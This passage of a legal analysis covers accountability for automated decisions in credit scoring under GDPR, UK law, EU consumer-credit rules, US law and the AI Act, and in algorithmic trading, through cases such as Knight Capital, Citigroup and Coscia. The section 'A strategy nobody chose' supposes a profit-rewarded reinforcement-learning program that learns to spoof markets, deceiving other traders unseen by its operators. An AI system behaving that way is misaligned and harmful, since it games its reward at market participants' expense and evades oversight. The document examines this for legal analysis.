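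Germany has also tried to give credit scoring a firmer legal basis, using the exception for decisions that national law authorises. The new section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), a technology trade association, supported the aim but complained that a February draft would not provide legal certainty.

### What an explanation has to contain

*SCHUFA* established that OQ could demand an explanation from the agency, but not how good the explanation had to be. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know why, and the agency invoked its trade secrets.

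The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people would not understand the formulas. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

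The Wiesbaden court applied these principles when OQ's case came back to it in late 2025. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA has to rank the factors behind her score by influence and explain how changes in them would affect the score, but can keep its exact formulas secret. TeamBank had argued that the score was only one of many considerations, such as income and existing debts, but the court found that the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply.

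For the applicant who was in hospital, such an explanation might be that three missed payments in one spring lowered her score more than anything else, and that she would have passed without them. She can act on that, but she still needs someone at the bank who can hear why she missed the payments and change the result.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

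A British bank no longer needs a special exception to refuse a loan automatically, as long as it does not use sensitive information such as health data. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The campaign group Public Law Project told Parliament that this removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data are involved. The practical difference for a loan applicant may be small, because many EU lenders could already use the exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The British lender does not have to show that necessity.

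Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as in a credit score. An officer who has only a score to go on therefore has a weak claim to meaningful involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, advises that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. This is close to the European regulators' test.

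Regulatory guidance and ministerial regulations could make the British test more precise. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Ministers can also make regulations that declare particular kinds of human involvement meaningful or not. In principle, a minister could use this power to approve quick reviews that a court would have called a formality. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU.

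In both the UK and the EU, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply if the human involvement is real. If a bank officer has properly studied an applicant's file, the applicant has no right under these provisions to a second human review. That makes sense if the first review was good, but it also gives the bank a reason to exaggerate what its officers do, since a convincing account of human review lets it avoid hearing objections.

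### Consumer credit: no need to argue about "solely"

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) avoids much of this difficulty. Member states have had to apply their implementing laws since 20 November 2026, and the directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, though not mortgages. Article 18 gives applicants rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. A bank that uses a computer-generated score in the assessment therefore cannot avoid these rights by adding a loan officer, however diligent.

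The applicant can request human intervention from the lender, including a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must promptly tell her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

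The lender bears these duties, though under SCHUFA it was the party least able to explain the score. A bank that buys scores will presumably have to get enough information from the agency to answer its customers, or stop buying scores. The review does not entitle anyone to a loan. The directive allows a bank to lend only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so sympathy for the applicant's stay in hospital is not enough. The officer would have to conclude that her missed payments are a poor guide to whether she will pay in future, which is quite plausible in her case.

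### Reasons without a human

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, do not require a human to make or review the decision to refuse a loan. Regulation B expressly allows lenders to use statistically sound credit-scoring systems, as well as "judgmental" systems in which a person evaluates the applicant.

A lender that refuses an applicant must give her an *adverse-action notice*, generally within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the bank's internal standards. The reasons must come from the factors actually scored if a scoring system made the decision, or from the parts of her record actually reviewed if a person made it.

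According to Verfassungsblog, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee, together with the key factors that lowered it, regardless of how a lender later uses the score. American consumers can therefore get this information without showing that a bank relied heavily on the score.

The applicant would probably learn quickly that her missed payments were the reason. She could dispute an error in her file with the agency, but the file is accurate, and federal credit law gives her no right to have a person hear her explanation. The American rules work well for exposing false information but help much less when accurate information is misleading.

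### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the individual decision. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed) must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a particular result, and stop the system safely.

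Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the bank. The bank must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. An agency that runs its own scoring system may also be a deployer, and would then need its own overseers.

Neither article requires a human to approve every refusal. A bank could comply by having a trained team watch the pattern of results, investigate anomalies and reverse decisions that look wrong, though an applicant might never have her file read. A bank could also have an officer click through every application and still break Article 26 because the officer lacked the training or authority to disagree.

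The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does. The list also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. In medicine, it covers emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services.

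The Act covers most clinical AI by another route, because it is a medical device, or part of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The blood-thinner software probably belongs in this group, if it is complex enough to count as AI. The program that proposes selling 400,000 shares is not on the list.

None of these duties bound the bank in December 2026. They were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design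 changes significantly, so an old scoring model could remain outside the rules after December 2027.

### Two loan officers

Two hypothetical loan officers show how much these laws differ. Both work for banks that buy credit scores from an agency, and both are formally allowed to overrule them. The fast officer approves the software's recommendation on 200 applications an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and lends to two of 1,000 applicants with low scores. The careful officer spends ten minutes on each file, notices that the hospital patient's missed payments all fell within one spring, and calls her to find out why. This officer lends to 150 of 1,000 similar applicants.

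| Law | Fast officer | Careful officer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the bank | Probably a solely automated decision. The bank needs an exception and has to offer a real review | A human decision, outside Article 22 |
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the agency after SCHUFA | Producing the score is itself a decision | Probably not a decision, if the bank can show what else it considered |
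| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Probably no meaningful human involvement. The refusal is lawful, but the safeguards apply | Meaningful human involvement, so the safeguards do not apply |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The applicant can demand an explanation and a human review | The applicant has the same rights |
| US federal credit law | The bank owes specific reasons, based on the factors scored | The bank owes specific reasons, based on what the officer reviewed |
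| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | The bank probably breaks Article 26 if it relies on this officer for oversight | The bank complies if the officer is trained and supported |

A bank officer who reviews 200 applications in an hour could more easily argue that the decisions were their own if the bank's software sorted the applications first. If 190 were obvious approvals, the officer might have several minutes for each of the other ten. A court would need to know how the officer spent the hour as well as the number of applications.

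A careful officer who reads every file but agrees with 995 of 1,000 refusals is harder to classify. This officer passes the regulators' test because they consider the relevant data and have the power to change the result. But the figures look just like those that led the CJEU to treat SCHUFA's score as the decision, and in Germany a court would presume that the score caused each refusal. The agency's best evidence would be the bank's notes, if they showed that the officer had found independent reasons in the files, because without notes nobody could distinguish this officer from the fast one.

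A data-protection regulator would not normally fine the officer in any of these cases. It can fine the company responsible for a breach of Article 22 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The officer's involvement determines which rules the bank has to follow, but it does not make the officer personally answerable to the applicant.

A bank comparing staff time might reasonably get rid of the fast officer. Clicking through 1,000 refusals at 18 seconds each takes five hours, and the bank still has to offer a proper review to anyone who objects. Reading all 1,000 files at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. If the bank refused automatically and 5% of applicants objected, the careful officer could review those 50 files in a little over eight hours. UK law allows this arrangement, and EU law does too if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.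 But it helps only people who object, and an applicant just out of hospital may not have the energy to do so.

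## Who answers for a trade or investment recommendation made by a program?

The European rules on algorithmic trading generally apply whether or not a human approves what the program proposes. Having a trader read every order therefore changes much less than having a loan officer read every file, which can take a bank's refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The trading rules require firms to put people in charge at several stages of a program's life, most of them before a trader sees any order.

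The most detailed of these rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and it still applied there in February 2026.

### What the trader's click changes

Under MiFID II, a firm engages in *algorithmic trading* when a computer automatically determines some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". Having traders approve every order does not by itself take a firm outside this definition, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026 by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators. Even if a trader approves the order, an algorithm has still chosen, for example,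 its quantity. The briefing is non-binding guidance, but national regulators are likely to follow it.

A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided that no algorithm then executes the order. In the share-split example, the firm is trading algorithmically if the program fills in an order to sell 400,000 shares and the trader clicks "approve". It may not be if the program only shows that the share price has halved, and the trader decides what to sell and types the order. But the firm would also have to sell the shares without using an algorithm to break the order into smaller ones, which is unusual for a sale of that size.

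In the example used from here on, the program fills in the order, the trader clicks, and a second algorithm sells the shares in smaller portions. RTS 6 then requires the firm to involve the following people.

| Stage | Who is involved | What they might have to explain about the 400,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or changing the software | The person who made each material change, whom the firm's records must identify | Why the program treats a halved price as a crash |
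| Putting it into use | A person designated by senior management, who authorises deployment | Whether anybody tested the program on a share split |
| Changing the live system | A designated reviewer, who looks at a material change before it happens | Why a new price feed did not adjust for splits |
| Trading | The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk-control team, both monitoring in real time | Why nobody reacted to an unusually large sale |
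| Stopping | Staff with access to the *kill function*, which cancels the firm's unexecuted orders | Why they took so long to use it |
| Yearly review | The risk-management team, which assesses the systems, and the senior managers who approve its assessment | Why the last assessment missed the problem |

None of the people listed in the table has to approve individual orders. The trader is there because someone has to watch the algorithm, and the firm could remove the "approve" button without breaking any of these rules. The button might help the firm only with the duty to have someone authorise deployment. That duty covers only algorithms "leading to order execution", so a firm could argue that it does not apply to a program whose proposals traders carry out by hand. That argument is weak if a single click sends the order.

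The independent team must be able to challenge the trader. ESMA would not accept the head of the trading desk in this role, nor the IT department, which lacks the power to challenge traders. Compliance staff must also either have access to the kill function themselves or be able to reach someone who does at all times.

RTS 6 also requires automatic limits on orders. If the share in the example cost £10 before the split and £5 after it, the order is worth £2 million. A price collar, which blocks orders too far from the market price, would let it through, because £5 is the market price. A maximum order value of £3 million would also let it through. A maximum of 250,000 shares would block the sale, but only because nobody had yet adjusted that limit for the split. The trader could not simply override the block. ESMA expects risk and compliance staff to take part in any change to such a limit,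 and one of them might ask why this share needs a higher one.

### The name in the transaction report

After the sale, the firm must report it to the regulator. Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2017/590, given in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires the report to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. This requirement applies when the firm trades for itself or for a client who has given it discretion, as the pension fund has. According to Better Regulation, a separate field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for how the firm executed the trade.

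The regulation's preamble, reproduced by Lexaris, states that people or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse". The wording is odd because an algorithm cannot be fined. In practice, investigators can take the algorithm's identifier to the firm and ask for the records that RTS 6 requires it to keep, which show who made and approved each material change.

If a program proposes a sale and a trader approves it, the firm must decide which of them to report. The current rule covers only decisions made by several people, for which the firm must name the person with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand.

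New British rules will replace this one on 3 April 2028. They keep both identifiers but cut the report from 65 fields to 52, which the FCA expects to help save firms more than £100 million a year (*Improving the UK transaction reporting regime*, 2026). Under the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), if "more than one person or algorithm" takes an investment decision, the firm must determine "the person taking the primary responsibility". Read literally, this puts a human's name in the report whenever a trader and a program decide together. The FCA may not have intended this, because the parallel rule on execution requires firms to set criteria for choosing a "person or algorithm".

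The FCA's guidance adds that the person named should have some practical involvement in such decisions, and that it may be wrong to name senior managers who have little involvement. This discourages a firm from naming its head of trading on every report, but it makes the trader who approves the program's trades the person most likely to be named. Being named is not a finding of fault, but it affects whom an investigator calls first, and Elish's worry about blaming the nearest human applies here.

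### Bought software and software that learns

Many firms buy their trading algorithms. Under Article 4 of the European Commission's regulation, a firm that does so remains fully responsible for its obligations and must know enough about the software to meet them. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm inspect test records and stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the share-split error was in bought software, the firm might recover money from the supplier, but it would still answer to the regulator, even if the supplier had promised that the software complied.

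RTS 6 does not mention AI, and trading algorithms are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. ESMA therefore tries to fit AI into the existing rules. Its briefing recommends that regulators check how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessments. RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This would be hard for a firm using a large neural network, and ESMA does not specify how good the explanation has to be.

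A firm must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA's briefing lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should make a firm consider retesting. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It says some firms already use neural networks, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards) and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then acts on, often with no human involved. A firm might test the conventional software thoroughly and still have little idea what trades the signals will trigger.

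### Advice from a program

An automated adviser may recommend investments based on a client's answers to some questions and leave the client to decide whether to buy them. EU law requires a firm that gives such advice to assess *suitability*. The firm must find out about the client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses and goals, and recommend only investments that fit. The same duty applies when a firm manages a client's money.

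Under Article 54 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), a firm remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment even when software carries out all or part of it. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU. American law reaches much the same result without a special rule, because an investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act in their interest. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confirmed in 2017 that this duty covers automated advisers.

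The reason is that a lighter duty for software would let a firm save advisers' salaries and also shed part of its liability for what those advisers would have noticed. Suppose an automated adviser has 20,000 clients, and its questionnaire covers age and attitude to risk but not when they will need the money. 600 of them plan to buy a home within a year, which a human adviser would probably have learned in conversation. The program puts £30,000 of each client's savings into shares, which fall by 20%, so the 600 lose £3.6 million in total. They could not have corrected the questionnaire, and many would not have known that a question was missing.

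Article 54 does not require a human adviser to look at any recommendation. The firm, as a legal person, answers for the advice, although in the UK a senior manager may also have to answer for the part of the business that gave it. The suitability duty is the same with or without a human adviser, so the firm has no reason to exaggerate what its advisers do. This makes the rule harder to evade than the safeguards for automated credit decisions, which a bank can avoid by giving a convincing account of human review.

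### The chief executive's signature

The United States places more responsibility on the chief executive. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers with direct access to the markets to maintain controls against erroneous orders and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

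Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years, to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending many smaller ones, and it counted the shares traded so that it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

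In late July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started running Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should. While processing 212 customer orders, the server made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

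People at Knight had some chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. After trading started, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

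The chief executive had signed the yearly certification in March. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake the chief executive had not noticed, but still counted it as one of the firm's violations. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications with a similar mistake. The SEC's order (2013) was against the firm alone, so the technician and the chief executive paid nothing under it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had already cost it, without admitting or denying the findings.

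A correctly worded certificate would not have stopped the trades, since the technician made the mistake four months after the chief executive signed. The certificate is useful because it makes the chief executive ask what the firm's controls are before signing. Knight's reviewers had never considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event. The European requirement that a designated person review changes to the live system is much closer than the certificate to what Knight lacked.

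The SEC first charged a chief executive over the certification in 2016. It found that Paul Davis of the Utah broker Wilson-Davis had signed without being familiar with the rule or knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it (SEC, 2016). Davis paid a $25,000 penalty, which is small for a chief executive, but the case establishes that signing without asking about compliance is itself a violation.

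American rules also apply to the individuals who design trading programs. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers under the SEC, lists on its *Market Access Rule* page a notice about a registration requirement for staff involved in the "design, development or significant modification" of algorithmic trading strategies. Since January 2017, those primarily responsible for this work, or for supervising it day to day, have had to pass an exam and register as securities traders. FINRA can then discipline them personally and bar them from the industry. Had the requirement existed in 2012, it would probably have covered whoever designed Knight's order router, but probably not the technician, because copying files to a server is not designing a strategy.

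### Seven hundred and eleven warnings

Unlike Knight's staff, who had no useful alert, the Citigroup trader in London who created a $444 billion order in May 2022 received hundreds of alerts. The FCA's final notice explains why they did not help.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index, each worth about $7,684. One field on the screen should have multiplied the units by their price to show the value of the order. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used minus one as the price and the field showed minus 58 million. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, moved on without checking other fields that showed the true total.

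A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and others were *soft blocks*, which a trader can. The soft block for the order's total value could not display that value, again because market data was missing. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final pop-up gave the value of the rest as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

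That last click is hard to excuse, because the figure was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. But the FCA focused on the firm's conduct. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of such orders since 2013, but the firm had not introduced one in London, where it would have cancelled the entire order. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* suggests that traders may even have got into the habit of dismissing warnings unread because of how the screen worked.

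Others at Citigroup were also supposed to be monitoring trades. Eight minutes before the order, the desk that monitored internal trades had handed its duties to another desk because of staff leave. The covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and phoned around the firm to find out why European markets were falling. The trader was the first to recognise the mistake, 13 minutes after making it. A separate monitoring team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The firm lost $48 million.

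People were involved at nearly every stage where RTS 6 requires them, but automatic blocks still stopped most of the mistaken order. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion hard block in London. That limit is almost 70 times the size of the intended trade, but it would have stopped the mistaken order. Regulators fined the firm in 2024.

ESMA now recommends that overriding a soft block should require active input, such as retyping the order's details. This would help only if the firm asked for the right details. The Citigroup trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong box again, but having to type the total value in dollars would probably have exposed the mistake.

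### Whose state of mind counts?

In the Knight and Citigroup cases, regulators did not have to prove that anyone meant to disrupt the market. But some offences and contract disputes depend on what a person intended. When programs make the trades, courts have to decide whose state of mind matters, and at what moment.

The American trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs that traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Suppose a contract is trading at $100 and such a program is set to buy it for less. It places a small order to buy at $99 and, at almost the same time, some large orders to sell. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, somebody fills the small order at $99, and the program cancels the large ones. It can then do the same in reverse to sell at a higher price. American law calls this *spoofing*, which the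 statute defines as placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades, according to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

Cancelling an order is legal and common. It is an offence only if the trader already intends to cancel when placing the order, and here a program placed the orders faster than any human could form an intention about each one. The prosecution therefore looked at what Coscia had wanted when he commissioned the programs. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). The appeal court also found the code's conditions for cancelling consistent with a program designed to withdraw the large orders if they risked being filled, according to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives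 Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*.

The trading record supported the same conclusion. National Law Review reports that 35.61% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. A jury convicted him on all counts in November 2015, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). According to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal*, the same court has since upheld other traders' fraud convictions for spoofing, including that of a defendant who argued that he had not realised it was wrong.

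The programmer in Coscia's case was a witness, but in 2018 American prosecutors charged another programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. Thakkar's company had written software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function of the software kept moving Sarao's orders to the back of the queue, so they were unlikely to trade. At Thakkar's trial in Chicago in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy for lack of evidence, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and the prosecutors then dropped the case.

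A programmer is not guilty merely because a customer uses his tool to commit a crime. The prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar knew what Sarao intended and meant to help him. The defence could reply that Thakkar had built what a client ordered. That argument would be much harder to make for a programmer whose client had asked for a decoy.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, was a contract dispute about what a programmer knew. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. When the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price, the program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April 2017 a fault at Quoine removed most orders from the exchange, and the exchange's software automatically closed some customers' positions by trading at B2C2's fallback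 price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake. Such a mistake could undo the contracts only if B2C2 had known about it, but no human at B2C2 was involved when the programs traded. The majority of the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not thought anyone would accept the fallback price by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. The judges considered this approach right for a *deterministic* program, which always produces the same output from the same input and so only carries out what its programmer decided.

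Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The trades were made at 250 times the market price, so that trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

*Quoine* and *Coscia* seem to disagree about whether the programmer or the trader matters, in large part because their facts differ. The man who wrote B2C2's program was also a founder of the company, so his knowledge was the company's knowledge. Coscia hired someone else to write his code, but the purpose was still his own. If an investment firm buys a program from a supplier, the supplier's programmer may never have heard of the firm or the shares it trades, so it would make more sense to ask what the people who set up and ran the program at the firm knew.

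### A strategy nobody chose

In all these cases, people had specified what the program should do. Suppose instead that a firm uses reinforcement learning to train a program and rewards it only for profit. After millions of simulated trades, the program learns that placing large orders and cancelling them moves prices in its favour. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knows about it.

Much of the evidence that convicted Coscia would be missing if a program had learned to spoof in training. Its designer would testify that the firm had asked for profit, not decoys. The code would contain no instruction to cancel an order that was about to trade, only numerical weights that produce this behaviour. The trading record might look the same as Coscia's, with one in 1,250 large orders filled, but it would no longer be evidence of what any human had wanted. Carelessness in training the program would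 probably not be enough to convict either, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, stated in 2013 guidance that spoofing requires more than recklessness.

But if the head of the desk reads a report on the program's cancellations, understands the pattern and leaves the program running, a jury could infer that he or she intends what it does next. This gives managers a reason not to read such reports. RTS 6 counters this incentive by requiring real-time monitoring of every algorithm, and a manager who ignored the alerts would at least put the firm in breach of that duty.

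European law also relies less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, of which the UK has kept its own version, orders that give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price can count as manipulation even if nobody meant to mislead. A regulator could therefore fine a firm for behaviour its program had learned, even though a criminal court might be unable to convict anyone.

The majority's approach in *Quoine* also works badly for such a program. Its programmer knows what the program is rewarded for, but not what it will offer in a thin market. A court that looked only at the programmer's knowledge would nearly always find that the programmer didn't know of the mistake, so the other side could hardly ever get out of a trade, even when the mistake was obvious. The trial judge in *Quoine* recognised that the law might have to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind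 of its own. Mance's test would still work, because it does not depend on who wrote the program or how. But traders could be less sure that a deal would stand, since a court might later decide that a reasonable person would have seen a mistake in it.

The rules on records are also hard to apply to programs that learn continuously. The algorithm's identifier in a transaction report must be unique to a "set of code or trading strategy", but a program that keeps learning can change its strategy while its code stays the same. If it adjusts itself after every trade, the designated person has no finished version to test and authorise. A firm can avoid this by freezing the program while it trades, retraining it once a month and having someone approve each new version. The program would adapt more slowly, but the firm would know who had approved each version.

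## When can a senior manager be punished for what a firm's AI did?

An investment firm that records who approved each version of its trading program can identify who should answer a regulator's questions. In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime also lets the regulator hold accountable the senior manager who ran that part of the business.

The regime came out of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards complained that senior bankers sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". Committees had taken the decisions, and executives could say that nobody had told them what was going wrong. The regime has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Parliament was not thinking about AI, but executives could make a similar excuse about it by saying that nobody could have known what the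 model was doing.

### From approval to punishment

A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job. Once the firm is satisfied that the candidate is fit for the role, it applies to the FCA or, for many of the top jobs at banks and insurers, to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that the candidate will answer for. Larger firms also keep a map of how their managers' responsibilities fit together. If something goes wrong, the statement is the regulator's best evidence against a manager who says the failure happened in somebody else's department.

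The certification half of the regime covers less senior staff who could still do serious harm, including those who sign off trading algorithms. Their employer, rather than a regulator, has to certify once a year that they are fit for their jobs.

To punish a senior manager for a firm's breach, the FCA has to prove four things under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000:

1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
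2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the firm broke it.
4. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

The PRA has a similar power. Most of the argument is likely to be about the fourth point. Under its guidance, the FCA considers what a competent manager would have done at the time, in that job and in those circumstances, which should rule out hindsight.

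Under an act of 2013, a bank's senior manager would have been guilty unless he or she could show that the steps taken were reasonable. In 2016, Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator. This matters for AI because the evidence may be missing. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly refuses 500 claims and nobody can establish why. Under the 2013 version, the manager would have had to justify his or her conduct or be punished. Now the regulator has to show what the manager should have done differently. It does not have to explain the model, though, and its case is easier to prove if the manager kept no record of how the firm tested it.

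Regulators can also punish a senior manager under their conduct rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these separately require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. A regulator can enforce this requirement without first proving that the firm broke another rule. A further conduct rule lets managers delegate only to an appropriate person, whom they must then oversee. Software is not a person, so a manager who hands decisions on claims to a program has probably not delegated responsibility for them to anyone.

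A regulator can fine the manager, publish a censure, suspend or restrict the manager's approval, or ban the manager from the industry. The fine has no upper limit. In most cases the FCA starts from a percentage of what the manager earned in the job, up to 40% for the most serious misconduct, and the firm is not allowed to pay the fine or insure the manager against it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also be prosecuted and jailed for up to seven years. The prosecution has to prove that the manager knew of the risk, and few AI failures are likely to have that result.

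### Several managers, no head of AI

The regime has no separate role for AI. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* notes that the FCA once consulted on giving one senior manager a prescribed responsibility for it. The FCA and PRA have since decided against this and told a parliamentary inquiry that they saw no need for a dedicated role.

Suppose an insurer buys a tool that decides home-insurance claims. According to Addleshaw Goddard, attention is likely to fall on the chief operations officer, who is normally responsible for technology, while the chief risk officer is responsible for how the firm controls its risks. But the head of claims is still responsible for whether customers get the right decision. After a failure, the regulator could ask the operations officer whether the system was tested, the risk officer why nobody had set a limit on its errors, and the head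 of claims why nobody noticed that customers were complaining. Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that the head of claims could avoid responsibility by blaming the other two.

This overlap has some merit, because a head of AI might know very little about burst pipes, and without it the head of claims might leave the tool to him or her. But it also revives the problem of many hands. The regulator has to prove its case against each manager separately, and each can argue that the steps he or she took were reasonable given what the others were supposed to be doing. Some of the people who understood the tool best may also be out of reach because they are not the insurer's senior managers, such as the supplier's engineers or a technical expert at the insurer who had doubts about the tool but was never asked.

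A firm can reduce the problem by writing AI into its statements of responsibilities. For example, "responsible for deciding which claims the software may refuse without a human" leaves much less room for argument than "responsible for claims systems".

### What Carlos Abarca did not do

The most useful precedent is a 2018 IT failure at the British bank TSB, which did not involve AI. In April that year, TSB moved its 5.2 million customers' accounts from the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform that SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built and would run. The data transferred safely, but the platform began to fail almost immediately. Many customers could not use online banking, every branch had problems, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022.

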